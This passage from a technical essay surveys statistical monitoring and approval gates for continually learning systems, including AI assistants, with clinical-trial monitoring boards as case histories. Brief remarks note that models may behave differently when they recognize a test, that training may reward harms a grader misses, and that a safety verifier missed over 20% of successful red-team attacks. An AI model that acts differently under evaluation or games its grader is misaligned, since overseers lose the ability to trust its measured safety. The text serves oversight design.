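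The method assumes that the loss has a maximum, that cases are independent, and that somebody supplies the right answers, even if late. It allows the population of cases to drift in any way. A change in the inputs triggers no alarm unless the loss also rises, and people are poor at guessing when it will. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digit within the image looked the least serious, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerated ten percentage points. The test raised no alarm on clean images.

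Comparison with a reference sample works poorly for rare harms. Ten harms in 1,000 reference cases are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8%, so a test against that sample could hardly detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The method can also use an absolute limit, and the operator of the imaginary assistant should choose that option.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses conformal martingales. For each new case, the monitor measures the model's prediction error and ranks it among the errors on a set of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An e-process is designed to grow when some ranks come up too often, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. The standard version assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *WATCH* relaxes this assumption by reweighting the earlier cases when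 the mix of inputs changes, so that a mild shift doesn't trigger an alarm.

In tests on three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change at a false alarm rate of 1%, while the risk tracker needed 537, 603 and 803. Most of the gap disappeared when both methods allowed occasional false alarms, as a CUSUM does. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the risk tracker needed 111, 154 and 193. The risk tracker's longer delays therefore came more from using a lifetime guarantee instead of an average run length than from the method itself.

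WATCH is less suited to a system that keeps learning, because it monitors a fixed model for changes in the data. Each nightly update changes the model on purpose, and a conformal martingale can respond to improvements. In one experiment, the standard martingale raised alarms after a shift that had made the predictions more reliable. The corrected version of the paper also adds the assumption that, once the values so far are known, their order doesn't help predict the next one. Online learning may violate this, since the newest batch of data can influence the next version of the model more than older batches do.

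*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how badly such assumptions can fail. On data from real forecasting systems, e-detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The alarms themselves did little harm, but the automatic response to them did damage. The paper notes that no existing detection method comes with a response that limits the harm when an alarm is wrong. It recommends running any monitor on data known to be clean and publishing how often it raises an alarm. An operator can do this easily by running the monitor on a frozen version of the system for a few weeks before connecting the monitor to anything that can halt the system's learning.

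Monitors can also miss harm confined to a small part of the traffic. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) built an e-process for calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies. It detected changes about as often as the best alternatives but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input range. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild loss of quality in a single topic. One e-process for all topics did not detect the loss at any sampling rate tried, but separate e-processes for each topic did.

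When ten groups of users are tested separately, each group's ratio must reach a higher threshold of 200 to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. At a 2% harm rate, that takes about 590 more cases from the affected group. If the groups are equally large, that group supplies only a tenth of the sample, so detection would take about five months. To detect harm sooner, the operator would have to grade more cases from the groups most at risk.

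### Which version the evidence describes

When a model changes during monitoring, an alarm can support three different conclusions, depending on the null hypothesis.

| Null hypothesis | Meaning of an alarm | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every version so far had a harm rate of 1% or less | At least one version was worse | The alarm doesn't identify the version, which may already be out of use |
| The average harm rate so far is 1% or less | Users have suffered more harm in total than the operator accepts | A good record can hide a bad current version |
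| The current version has a harm rate of 1% or less | The version now in use is too harmful | Only that version's own cases count |

The likelihood ratio tests the claim about every version. As with Wald's test, the versions may differ, and later ones may depend on past data.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the average loss, extending the risk tracker to image classifiers that adjust their weights as new images arrive. The method records the loss on each image from the version that handled it, and raises an alarm when the average is too high. This average is a sensible measure of what users have experienced so far, but a poor guide to whether to keep the latest update.

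Suppose the assistant runs for 100 days at a harm rate of 0.5%, and an update then raises the rate to 2%. The average rate since the start stays at or below 1% for another 50 days. In that time the assistant causes 500,000 harms beyond the accepted level, yet a perfect test of the average would correctly raise no alarm. A CUSUM would typically raise one within a week of the update because it doesn't let the earlier good record offset later harms.

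A test of the current version alone has to collect about 830 cases before the next update. With nightly updates, the operator can either grade eight times as many cases a day or freeze learning for eight days so that all the cases come from one version. A freeze therefore helps with measurement even before anyone is sure that something is wrong.

The operator can also test a copy of the system away from users. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that sends the same stream of prompts to a fixed reference version and to the current one. A program scores each answer, for toxicity for example, and a small neural network learns to tell the two sets of scores apart. An e-process grows as the network succeeds, and the operator can set the test to tolerate a small difference. If the scoring is automatic, thousands of prompts take little time, so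 all the evidence about the current system can come from a single version. But the prompts cannot reproduce users' reactions to the new answers, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

Continued learning may also remove the harm before the alarm comes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated a medical risk model as its patient population changed, with and without retraining. After a large change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a small change, the retrained model set off an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because it had already adapted. They describe the alarm's timing as the result of a competition between monitoring and updating. No alarm is needed if learning repairs the model first. The danger is that an update could make the measured outcome look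 better while harm continues elsewhere.

The analysis also requires the operator to keep monitoring data separate from the data used for updates. Otherwise the outcome of one case influences both the test and the next version, and the standard calculation of false alarms no longer applies. For the imaginary assistant, this separation removes almost no training data, because excluding the 100 graded interactions leaves 999,900 others.

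### Late outcomes and substitute signals

All of these tests assume that somebody knows whether each case was harmful. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, the nightly assistant updates 30 times before the first outcome is known. If the first of those updates doubled the harm rate, the assistant will have caused 300,000 harms beyond the accepted level before any test of outcomes can begin.

Operators therefore watch proxies, signals that arrive sooner. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone knew which were fraudulent. A combination of proxies detected every simulated change in the kinds of transactions, but missed the case in which the transactions looked the same and the relation between their features and fraud had changed. No method that examines only inputs could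 have detected that change, which skilled fraudsters try to produce.

Schirmer and colleagues tested another common proxy for the missing answers, the model's own uncertainty, on image classifiers. Updates can change the scale of a model's uncertainty without changing its accuracy, so after every update they reset the threshold for "uncertain" using 1,000 labeled images from before deployment. On badly distorted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for every updating method they tried, and it raised none on undistorted images. In a separate experiment, they set the learning rate so high that the classifier assigned every image to the same class. The monitor detected this collapse too, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own outputs.

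The proxy failed for methods that update only a network's last layer and had to be replaced with a different one. Only a stream of labeled cases can confirm that a proxy still tracks the real errors. With a language model, training on user feedback may also teach the model to sound confident. The operator therefore still needs a small sample of cases with real outcomes, and should prefer a proxy close to the harm itself, such as user complaints, to one based on the model's confidence in its own output.

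### Predictions that change the outcome

Some systems change the outcomes used to check their predictions. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of returning within a month. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for them, which halves the risk, and 200 patients return instead of 400. Judged by the records, the model then appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If doctors later trust the model less and arrange fewer appointments, returns rise even though the model hasn't changed.

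One response is to monitor only the patients whom doctors treated as usual. These patients tend to have low predicted risk, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the predictions changes. Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that the approach still works if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if the bias from unrecorded facts stays constant over time. The monitor must also compare patients with the same predicted risk rather than rely on overall accuracy.

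Even then, doctors' trust in the model can hide its failures. When the simulated change mostly affected high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly all of them, few untreated high-risk patients remained to reveal the change, and the alarm came much later. Trust made little difference when the change affected high-risk and low-risk patients alike.

A follow-up study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares ways of monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmissions and may change over time. Its criteria apply to the version in use at each moment, so they avoid the problem of averaging over versions. In the simulations, a monitor that ignored how doctors reacted to the predictions was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but one of the slowest in other settings. Among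 the monitors that accounted for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the predictions were overconfident in any subgroup.

Assigning treatments at random removes the doctors' influence from the data, but it did not always speed up detection. Detection was faster when predictions had worsened for the less common treatment, because random assignment gave that treatment to more patients. It was slower when predictions had worsened for the usual treatment. The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant whose warnings cause people to avoid a mistake. If withholding the newer version is ethically acceptable, a holdout group that uses the reference version provides a better comparison than the assistant's own record.

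### When the grader changes

The example has assumed so far that reviewers make no mistakes. In practice, operators often use another language model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmless. The measured harm rate combines correct detections with false ones:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

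| True harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 95% | 99% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 48% | 99% | 1.9% |

A fall of one percentage point in specificity raises the measured rate as much as a doubling of true harm, because 99% of the cases are harmless and a small error rate among them produces as many marks as all the real harms together. The last row is more worrying, because the measured rate stays the same when true harm doubles and the grader's sensitivity halves. That could happen if training rewards answers whose harm the grader misses.

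Li proposes a way to tell a changed grader from a changed product. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current grader regularly rescores anchors, and an e-process tests whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. Updates to the product can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from this test points to the grader. In the experiments, the grader was a Gemini model that its provider might replace without notice. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

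The common practice of running a significance test on a rolling window after every observation did much worse, giving false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Anchors also fail if the operator uses too few. With 50 anchors, rescored at a quarter of the frequency, the monitor attributed an artificial change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the product test raised its alarm long before the anchor test did.

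The number of anchors matters even more for rare harms. Noticing that specificity has fallen from 99% to 98% is the same statistical task as noticing that a harm rate has risen from 1% to 2%, so it takes about 830 gradings of harmless anchors on average. When the product learns, an unchanged grader can also become less accurate because the assistant now writes differently, and old anchors would not reveal this. People therefore need to check a fresh sample of the grader's verdicts on the newest version's answers, including answers the grader passed as harmless.

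### Harms too rare to count

For very rare harms, a test of rates has almost no harmful cases to count. If reviewers find no harm in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This bound is the rate p that would leave a 5% chance of finding no harm in n cases. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

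The rule still holds if the data are checked repeatedly. Suppose the gambler bets that the harm rate is zero, at odds that would be fair if it were p. Each harmless case multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p), and a single harm loses all of it. The money reaches $20 after about 3/p harmless cases, so Ville's inequality gives the same bound.

After a year without a single harm, the assistant's reviewers have 36,500 clean cases and an upper bound of about 1 harm in 12,000 interactions. At 1,000,000 interactions a day, there could still be as many as 82 harmful ones daily. To show that harm occurs less than once in a million interactions, the reviewers would need 3,000,000 clean cases, which would take 82 years at the present pace. Even then, the bound would apply only to the average rate across thousands of versions. For last night's version alone, 100 clean cases give an upper bound of 3%.

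This may be tolerable for rude answers, but not for instructions that lead to a death. If such an answer occurs once a day, a random sample of 100 interactions will include one about every 27 years. The operator needs a single-event trigger, a rule under which one confirmed case starts a fixed response, such as freezing learning while people investigate.

One event can also be strong statistical evidence. If the operator accepts one such harm per billion interactions and handles a million interactions a day, it expects one every 1,000 days. The chance of seeing any in the first 50 days is about 5%, so a single case by then would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. After three years, one case is about what the accepted rate predicts, but the operator may still want to know whether a recent update caused it.

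A trigger works only if somebody finds the event, so monitoring has to cover all the traffic. Complaints and incident reports help, and software can screen every answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study this kind of screening in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. While a language model writes, a second program, the verifier, keeps estimating the probability that the output is safe, and an alarm sounds when the estimate falls below a threshold. They use labeled examples to set the threshold so that the alarm sounds for no more than a chosen share of safe outputs.

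On mathematical problems, the simple threshold found wrong solutions roughly as well as a more complicated e-process, and it flagged them earlier, after about half of the text. Its success depended on the verifier. It found nearly all harmful answers with a verifier trained for that task, but less than 80% of successful attacks in red-team conversations, where the verifier was a general safety filter.

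These alarms are based on single outputs, so they do not test whether the system is becoming more harmful as it learns. Their guarantee also assumes that outputs in use resemble the labeled examples, which becomes less certain with each update. And there would be too many false alarms for an operator to let each alarm stop the learning. If the monitor flags 5% of safe outputs, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day on the assistant's answers. People would have to confirm a case before it stopped the learning, and the screening would need a far stricter threshold, which would let more harmful answers through.

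## Simulations: approving updates one at a time

Monitoring detects harm only after users have been exposed to it. An operator can instead use an approval gate, which tests each candidate update against a reference version and releases it only if it passes.

A gate that required proof that every update was better would block many harmless ones, so gates often permit a small loss, called a non-inferiority margin. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and the gate permits a loss of 0.5 percentage points per update. If the operator compares each update with the one before, 20 updates can lower accuracy to 80% even though every update passed. This would take less than three weeks with nightly updates, or about four days with an update every five hours. If the operator instead compares every update with the original version, the total permitted loss stays at 0.5 points.

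Clinical trial researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, because a series of drugs can get worse in the same way if each is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. The decline can happen even if the test never makes a mistake, so larger samples do not prevent it.

### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. US regulators were then considering whether to let manufacturers make planned changes without a new review each time. The paper trehas approval as online hypothesis testing, a series of tests in which each new hypothesis can depend on earlier results. At each step, a developer proposes a new diagnostic model, and the null hypothesis is that it is not an acceptable replacement for the earlier ones. An acceptable model must improve either sensitivity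 or specificity, and can be up to five points worse in the other.

The first error measure, the Bad Approval Count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window (15 steps in the simulations). An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved model, so bio-creep counts as an error.

The second measure, the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios, allows more mistakes when a developer makes real progress. A benchmark is an approved model that has passed a test of superiority over the previous benchmark. A bad benchmark is one that passed this test without being better than the previous benchmark.

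bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

For each fraction, the policy limits the ratio of the expected numerator to the expected denominator. The denominator counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

To stay within these limits, the operator uses alpha-investing. It starts with a budget of error probability, uses some for each test, and can later recover part of it. Under the count policy, the operator recovers the amount used for a test when that test leaves the window. Under the ratio policy, each new benchmark also lets the operator use more. If the window were endless, the operator would recover nothing under the count policy and would eventually be unable to approve anything. Statisticians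 call this alpha-death, the same problem that made a lifetime error budget nearly useless by the assistant's 365th update.

Both policies compare a candidate with the approved models from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure. This order removes the need to correct for the number of comparisons. A bad candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the significance level already limits the chance of that.

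The table gives the sensitivity of the approved models in three of the five simulations, averaged over 50 runs each. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Slow decline: final | Rises and falls: final | Growing training data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
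| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the Bad Approval Count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the slow decline, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each trade was acceptable by itself, but two in a row made the model worse on both measures. The policy that compared each proposed model with the latest approved one accepted these trades repeatedly and lost about seven points.

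When the proposed updates rose and fell in quality, comparing each one with the first model failed instead, because a system that had improved by ten points could lose nearly all of that gain and still pass. The two policies with error limits did well in both cases.

The drawback of caution is clearest in the last column, where the developer kept retraining on more data and most updates were improvements. Every policy that allowed updates ended above 95% sensitivity, but the error-limiting policies took longer to get there. Their average sensitivity over the run was about ten points lower than that of the policy that approved everything. If the harm in question is a missed diagnosis, that delay harms patients.

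The error limits also depend on a stable population. In another simulation, the ranking of two models could change over time. The count policy ended with a specificity of 63%, while the first model, left unchanged, would have had 77%. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of models is reasonably constant before using either policy. They also suggest that experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing populations and lets the approved model abstain from some predictions.

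### The best level so far as a reference

The reference score can also be one that only rises. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) test this on systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts instead of their weights. Their gates check the score in each task category separately against the current version's score, the starting version's score, or the best score recorded in that category.

In simulations with six categories and a permitted loss of five points, improvements in one category often hurt another. When the gate compared updates with the current version, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the problem. This happened in under 1% of runs when the gate compared updates with the starting version or the best score. But when it used the starting version, a category fell more than 20 points below its best level in up to 66%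 of runs, compared with at most 2% when it used the best score.

They also had a small language model revise a prompt for six kinds of mathematics problem. When gates checked only the average score, the score in at least one category fell by more than 20 points in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. By the final prompt, all these losses had shrunk below 20 points, so testing only that version would have missed them, even though people would have used the earlier versions in a deployed system.

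The protection reduced the improvement. Keeping any prompt with a higher average raised the score by 44 points, compared with 37 when the reference was the starting version and 34 when it was the best score. An operator could reserve the strictest reference for categories where a temporary loss is dangerous, such as refusing to help with weapons.

### When a gate refuses nearly everything

A gate that approves nothing never approves a harmful update, so a gate can't be judged by its error rate alone. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) examine this problem for robots that learn new tasks and might forget old ones. Their gates run the candidate and reference versions from the same starting conditions. Each pair of trials scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

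Suppose an update has left an old skill completely unchanged, so every pair scores 0. A range-based gate uses only the fact that scores lie between −1 and +1, and allows for the most variable results possible within that range. With a permitted loss ε, m comparisons and an error allowance α for the current update, it needs

n ≥ 2 ln(2m/α) / ε²

pairs per comparison. For three comparisons, a five-point margin and the first update's share of a 5% lifetime budget (α = 3.04%), that is 4,229 pairs. Each pair takes two trials, or episodes, so the three comparisons need 25,374 episodes to approve an update that has damaged nothing.

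A paired binomial gate instead counts wins and losses, and needs only 117 pairs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if no losses occur in n pairs, the upper bound on the loss rate is about 6/n. This is larger than the rule's 3/n because the gate divides its error allowance among 12 bounds. The upper bound falls below 5% at 117 pairs.

Ma and Wu then simulated robots that learned ten pushing tasks, with 32 runs of eight updates each. They ran both gates on the same 256 updates. The paired gate admitted 81 updates with 2,000 episodes per update and 229 with 20,000. The range-based gate admitted none in either case. None of the updates that the paired gate admitted broke the rules.

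In closed-loop runs, each decision affected what the robot learned next. The table shows the results with 2,000 episodes per update. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one proposed update met the standard but the robot adopted none of the updates that did.

| Method | Missed opportunities | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 100% | 31.4% |
| Training on the new task only, no gate | 99.4% | 28.1% |
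| Paired gate | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Training with replay, no gate | 0% | 100% |

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for each new one. It made the gate unnecessary here, because none of its updates damaged an old skill. A few updates broke the rules, but only by improving the new task too little. The comparison favors replay, because the simulator was synthetic and had one step, in which the robot chose a push and the program calculated how far the object moved. The robot also knew which task it faced and had enough storage for every example. Ma and Wu make no claim about physical robots.

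Approving an update to the imaginary assistant also takes a lot of evidence. Suppose its operator wants to show, at the 5% level, that an update has not raised the harm rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. Even if the old and new versions never differ in whether an answer is harmful, the paired method needs 598 prompts, each answered by both versions. Reviewers who together grade 100 answers a day would need twelve days to grade the resulting 1,196 answers for one night's update. A nightly gate therefore needs automatic grading or far more reviewers.

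A looser error limit can reduce the number of refusals. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of unacceptable updates among those approved, instead of the chance of approving even one. As in alpha-investing, each approval frees more of the error budget for later tests. In their experiments, language-model agents revised their own prompts and tools. A gate that approved any update with a higher score let through inferior updates 45.59% of the time, compared with 2.78% for theirs. Agents using their gate also ended with higher scores than those under stricter statistical gates such as *SGM* (2025), which has one error budget for all of a system's changes to itself. A gate can therefore improve the final result as well as prevent errors, at least when many proposals are bad.

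### Wearing out a test set

Collecting new test cases for every update is expensive, so developers reuse old ones. But a test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance only if the model does not depend on it. When developers build on the changes that scored well, each new version depends partly on chance features of that test set, so the score can rise while the system gets worse.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that using a test set to choose a model's inputs can inflate its test accuracy. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could predict new labels better than chance. The researchers selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. They reported that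 it was over 63% accurate on the test set and 50% accurate on new data.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the developer learns from each test. A holdout here is a set of test cases, not a group of users. The developer submits a model, and a program called Thresholdout compares its scores on the training and test sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new test data. The developer can test a very large number of models as long as few of them turn out to overfit.

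The simplest version answers only yes or no. After k answers there are at most 2^k possible histories, so a developer with a fixed method could have built at most 2^k models from them. A test set large enough to be accurate for all of them at once is safe to reuse. Suppose an operator wants every score to be within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, over a year of nightly candidates. A new test set each night would need about 2,060 cases, or 750,000 over the year. One reused set would need a little over 50,000. If the operator replaced the set after ten approvals, it would need about 13,900 by Hamm and Zhang's formula, because long runs of refusals reveal little.

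These savings depend on the test cases still resembling what users ask. A live assistant may need new cases because its users have changed, long before repeated use makes the old ones statistically unreliable.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows that limiting a gate to yes-or-no answers does not by itself prevent bad approvals. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases, and the gate tested each at the 10% level without correcting for the number of attempts. It approved at least one change that made the model worse in 75% of runs. The simulation measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the gate's estimate of the gain in AUC was at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025.

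The corrected gates kept the chance of approving even one bad update at 10%. The usual correction, which divides this error budget evenly among all possible tests, approved an average of only two out of 15 updates, most of which were good. A gate that passed the budget from each approved update to later ones, and accounted for how similar the updates were, approved an average of 5.5. Better statistical methods can therefore use the same data to approve some useful updates that a more cautious gate would reject.

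### Repeated updates to driving planners

A gate also fails if it measures the wrong thing. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in turn. They ran 24 series of updates, varying the training method, random seed and order of the groups. They compared the final versions with the deployed planner in closed loop, where the planner drives a simulated car and its choices affect what happens next. None of the 96 confidence intervals showed an improvement.

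For the weaker planner, PlanTF, retraining all the weights cut the driving score from 0.528 to 0.258 in the main run. With replay, it fell only to 0.454. Replay also helped in Ma and Wu's simulator, but this time the operator would have done better to skip the updates. Training on all seven groups together did not beat the deployed planners either, so forgetting does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

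An open-loop test would have given a different result. It measures how far the planned path lies from the human driver's path, without letting the planner drive. Two gates that used open-loop error would each have approved 6 of PlanTF's 12 final versions, and every version they approved drove worse in closed loop than the deployed planner. The decline was statistically detectable in three cases. Tests of text assistants on recorded conversations have the same weakness.

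The measured loss also depended on which earlier version the final one was compared with. A common measure of forgetting compares the final version with the planner's performance just after it learned each group. By that measure, PlanTF's average driving score barely changed (−0.007), but it fell by 0.135 compared with the deployed version. Most of the damage occurred during learning, before the starting point of the common measure.

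For the other planner, Diffusion Planner, training on one group of scenes labeled "stationary" caused most of the drop in performance. When that group came last, a method that trains only small added modules ended at 0.318, down from 0.823 at deployment. When it came fourth, the next update largely reversed the drop. As in Hamm and Zhang's experiment, checking only the final version could miss a failure that users would have encountered earlier.

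The main test had only 56 scenes from the seven groups, too few to detect small gains reliably. On a larger set of 630 scenes, all eight final versions tested still scored below the deployed planners. Li and colleagues created the series of updates by dividing up existing driving logs, so the results do not show how a fleet would perform if it learned from its own driving.

### Harmful approvals and refused improvements

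Whether a gate is worth having depends on the updates it receives. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula. Let p be the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G their average gain, and L the average loss from the others. If the gate approves a share a of the beneficial updates and b of the harmful ones, the system improves on average when

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × L

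A gate therefore does better than releasing every update when the losses it prevents exceed the gains it blocks. Suppose a beneficial update gains 1 unit on average, a harmful one loses 3, and the gate approves half of the beneficial updates and 5% of the harmful ones. If 80% of proposed updates are beneficial, the average change per proposal is +0.37 with the gate and +0.20 without it. If 95% are beneficial, the averages are +0.47 with the gate and +0.80 without it, because the gate blocks more gains than it prevents losses.

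This explains much of the disagreement among the simulations. Every proposal in Feng and colleagues' slow decline belonged to a series of updates that made the system worse overall, so strict policies did well. In Ma and Wu's simulator, almost all the updates produced by replay were useful, so refusing updates meant losing improvements. The researchers chose these conditions, but an operator of a live system has to find out which ones apply. Average results are also a poor guide if one harmful update could cause deaths, because small gains may not make up for that, however many there are.

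Refused updates never reach users, so the operator cannot learn from ordinary use how much improvement the gate has blocked. After each run, Ma and Wu tested every candidate, including the refused ones, on a much larger set of cases. An operator could test a random sample of refused updates the same way. If most are improvements, the gate needs more data or a looser limit.

A simulator can do this exactly, because its program defines success and can test every candidate on every case. Live systems have no complete record of cases, and people may respond to an update in ways that no stored test case covers. For instance, they may trust a more fluent assistant with medical decisions they used to take to a doctor. The update could therefore pass every comparison with the reference version and still cause harm that appears only after release.

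## Case histories: how monitoring boards stopped clinical trials

When harm appears only in use, someone has to watch the results and decide when to stop. Large clinical trials give this job to a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), an independent group that reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether the trial should continue. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 case histories written by people involved in the trials. The editors chose the cases largely from their own experience, so the histories are better evidence of how boards reason than of how often they are right.

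### From the Greenberg report to the modern board

In March 1966, the Coronary Drug Project began enrolling men who had survived a heart attack. It eventually compared five drug treatments with a placebo in 8,341 men at 53 clinics. Its sponsor, the US National Heart Institute, was unsure how to oversee a trial of that size, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a committee led by Bernard Greenberg. The Greenberg report described a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial as "almost essential". It also called for a way to end a trial early if its question was answered sooner than expected, if the trial could no longer answer it, or if other research had made the trial unnecessary.

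At the time, the project's doctors saw the results at their meetings, with code letters in place of the drugs' names. In October 1967 Thomas Chalmers objected in a letter to the chairman of the project's Policy Board. Doctors who saw one drug doing better, perhaps by chance, might leave the trial to give it to their patients. Another worry was that doctors who knew the trends would more readily report the events they expected. In 1968 the project stopped showing its doctors the results by treatment group and set up a monitoring committee to review them.

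Today's boards generally have three to five members (DeMets, 2006, *Futility approaches to interim monitoring by data monitoring committees*). The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a US partnership that works on trial methods, describes good practice in its *Data Monitoring Committees* recommendations (2025). Before the first patient enrolls, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that covers the board's duties, meetings and statistical guidelines, and how to handle disagreements. The members include clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know trials, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient advocate. They are independent of the sponsor and declare possible conflicts of interest at every meeting.

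A board meeting usually has two or three parts. In the open session, the board discusses enrollment and data quality with the people running the trial. Those people leave before the closed session, in which a statistician shows the board the results for each treatment group. The voting members may then meet alone in an executive session. This firewall keeps the people running the trial from seeing trends in the results and reacting to them. The board can ask for extra analyses or call an unscheduled meeting without telling the sponsor.

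A monitoring board can only make recommendations. If the board and the sponsor cannot resolve a disagreement, the sponsor decides. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) advises the sponsor to then send its reasons and the board's written recommendation to regulators and ethics committees, which may take their own action.

### Clofibrate: a benefit that faded

The Coronary Drug Project tested five drugs, including clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. Three times in the first 30 months, the death rate on clofibrate was lower than on placebo by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold. The trial had no stopping boundary fixed in advance because its statisticians were still developing the methods. But the committee knew that with five drugs and repeated looks at the data, the chance of a false positive was far above 5%, perhaps 30% or 35%.

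The committee let the trial continue. When follow-up ended in the summer of 1974, 25.5% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 25.4% on placebo. If the committee had stopped the trial at one of the early peaks in the drug's apparent benefit, doctors would probably have prescribed clofibrate to heart patients, believing it saved lives.

### CAST: a harm that nobody expected

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave these patients encainide or flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, and assumed that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption for these two drugs and a third, moricizine.

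The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrollment began, and recommended adding a boundary for harm. This boundary would use an alpha-spending function and have a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The board called it advisory.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The members could have asked which group was which, but they decided there were too few deaths to act on and planned to meet again in six months. By late January 1989 the difference had grown, and the center that handled the data alerted the sponsor. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on March 2 and asked for a search for unreported deaths.

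The monitoring board met on April 16 and 17, when only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. Among patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 on placebo, and the combined results for all three drugs had crossed the boundary for harm. The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, and the sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day.

The September figures had already crossed the boundary. Late reports then changed the count for that date from 19 against 3 to 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. An automatic rule would therefore have stopped the drugs seven months sooner, even though the late reports would soon have weakened the evidence. Stopping earlier would have protected patients, but nobody could have known that from the September data. Paul Canner, who tells the Coronary Drug Project's story in the same book, thinks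 boards should always know which group is which. Boards need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and coded labels hide whether they are looking at harm or benefit.

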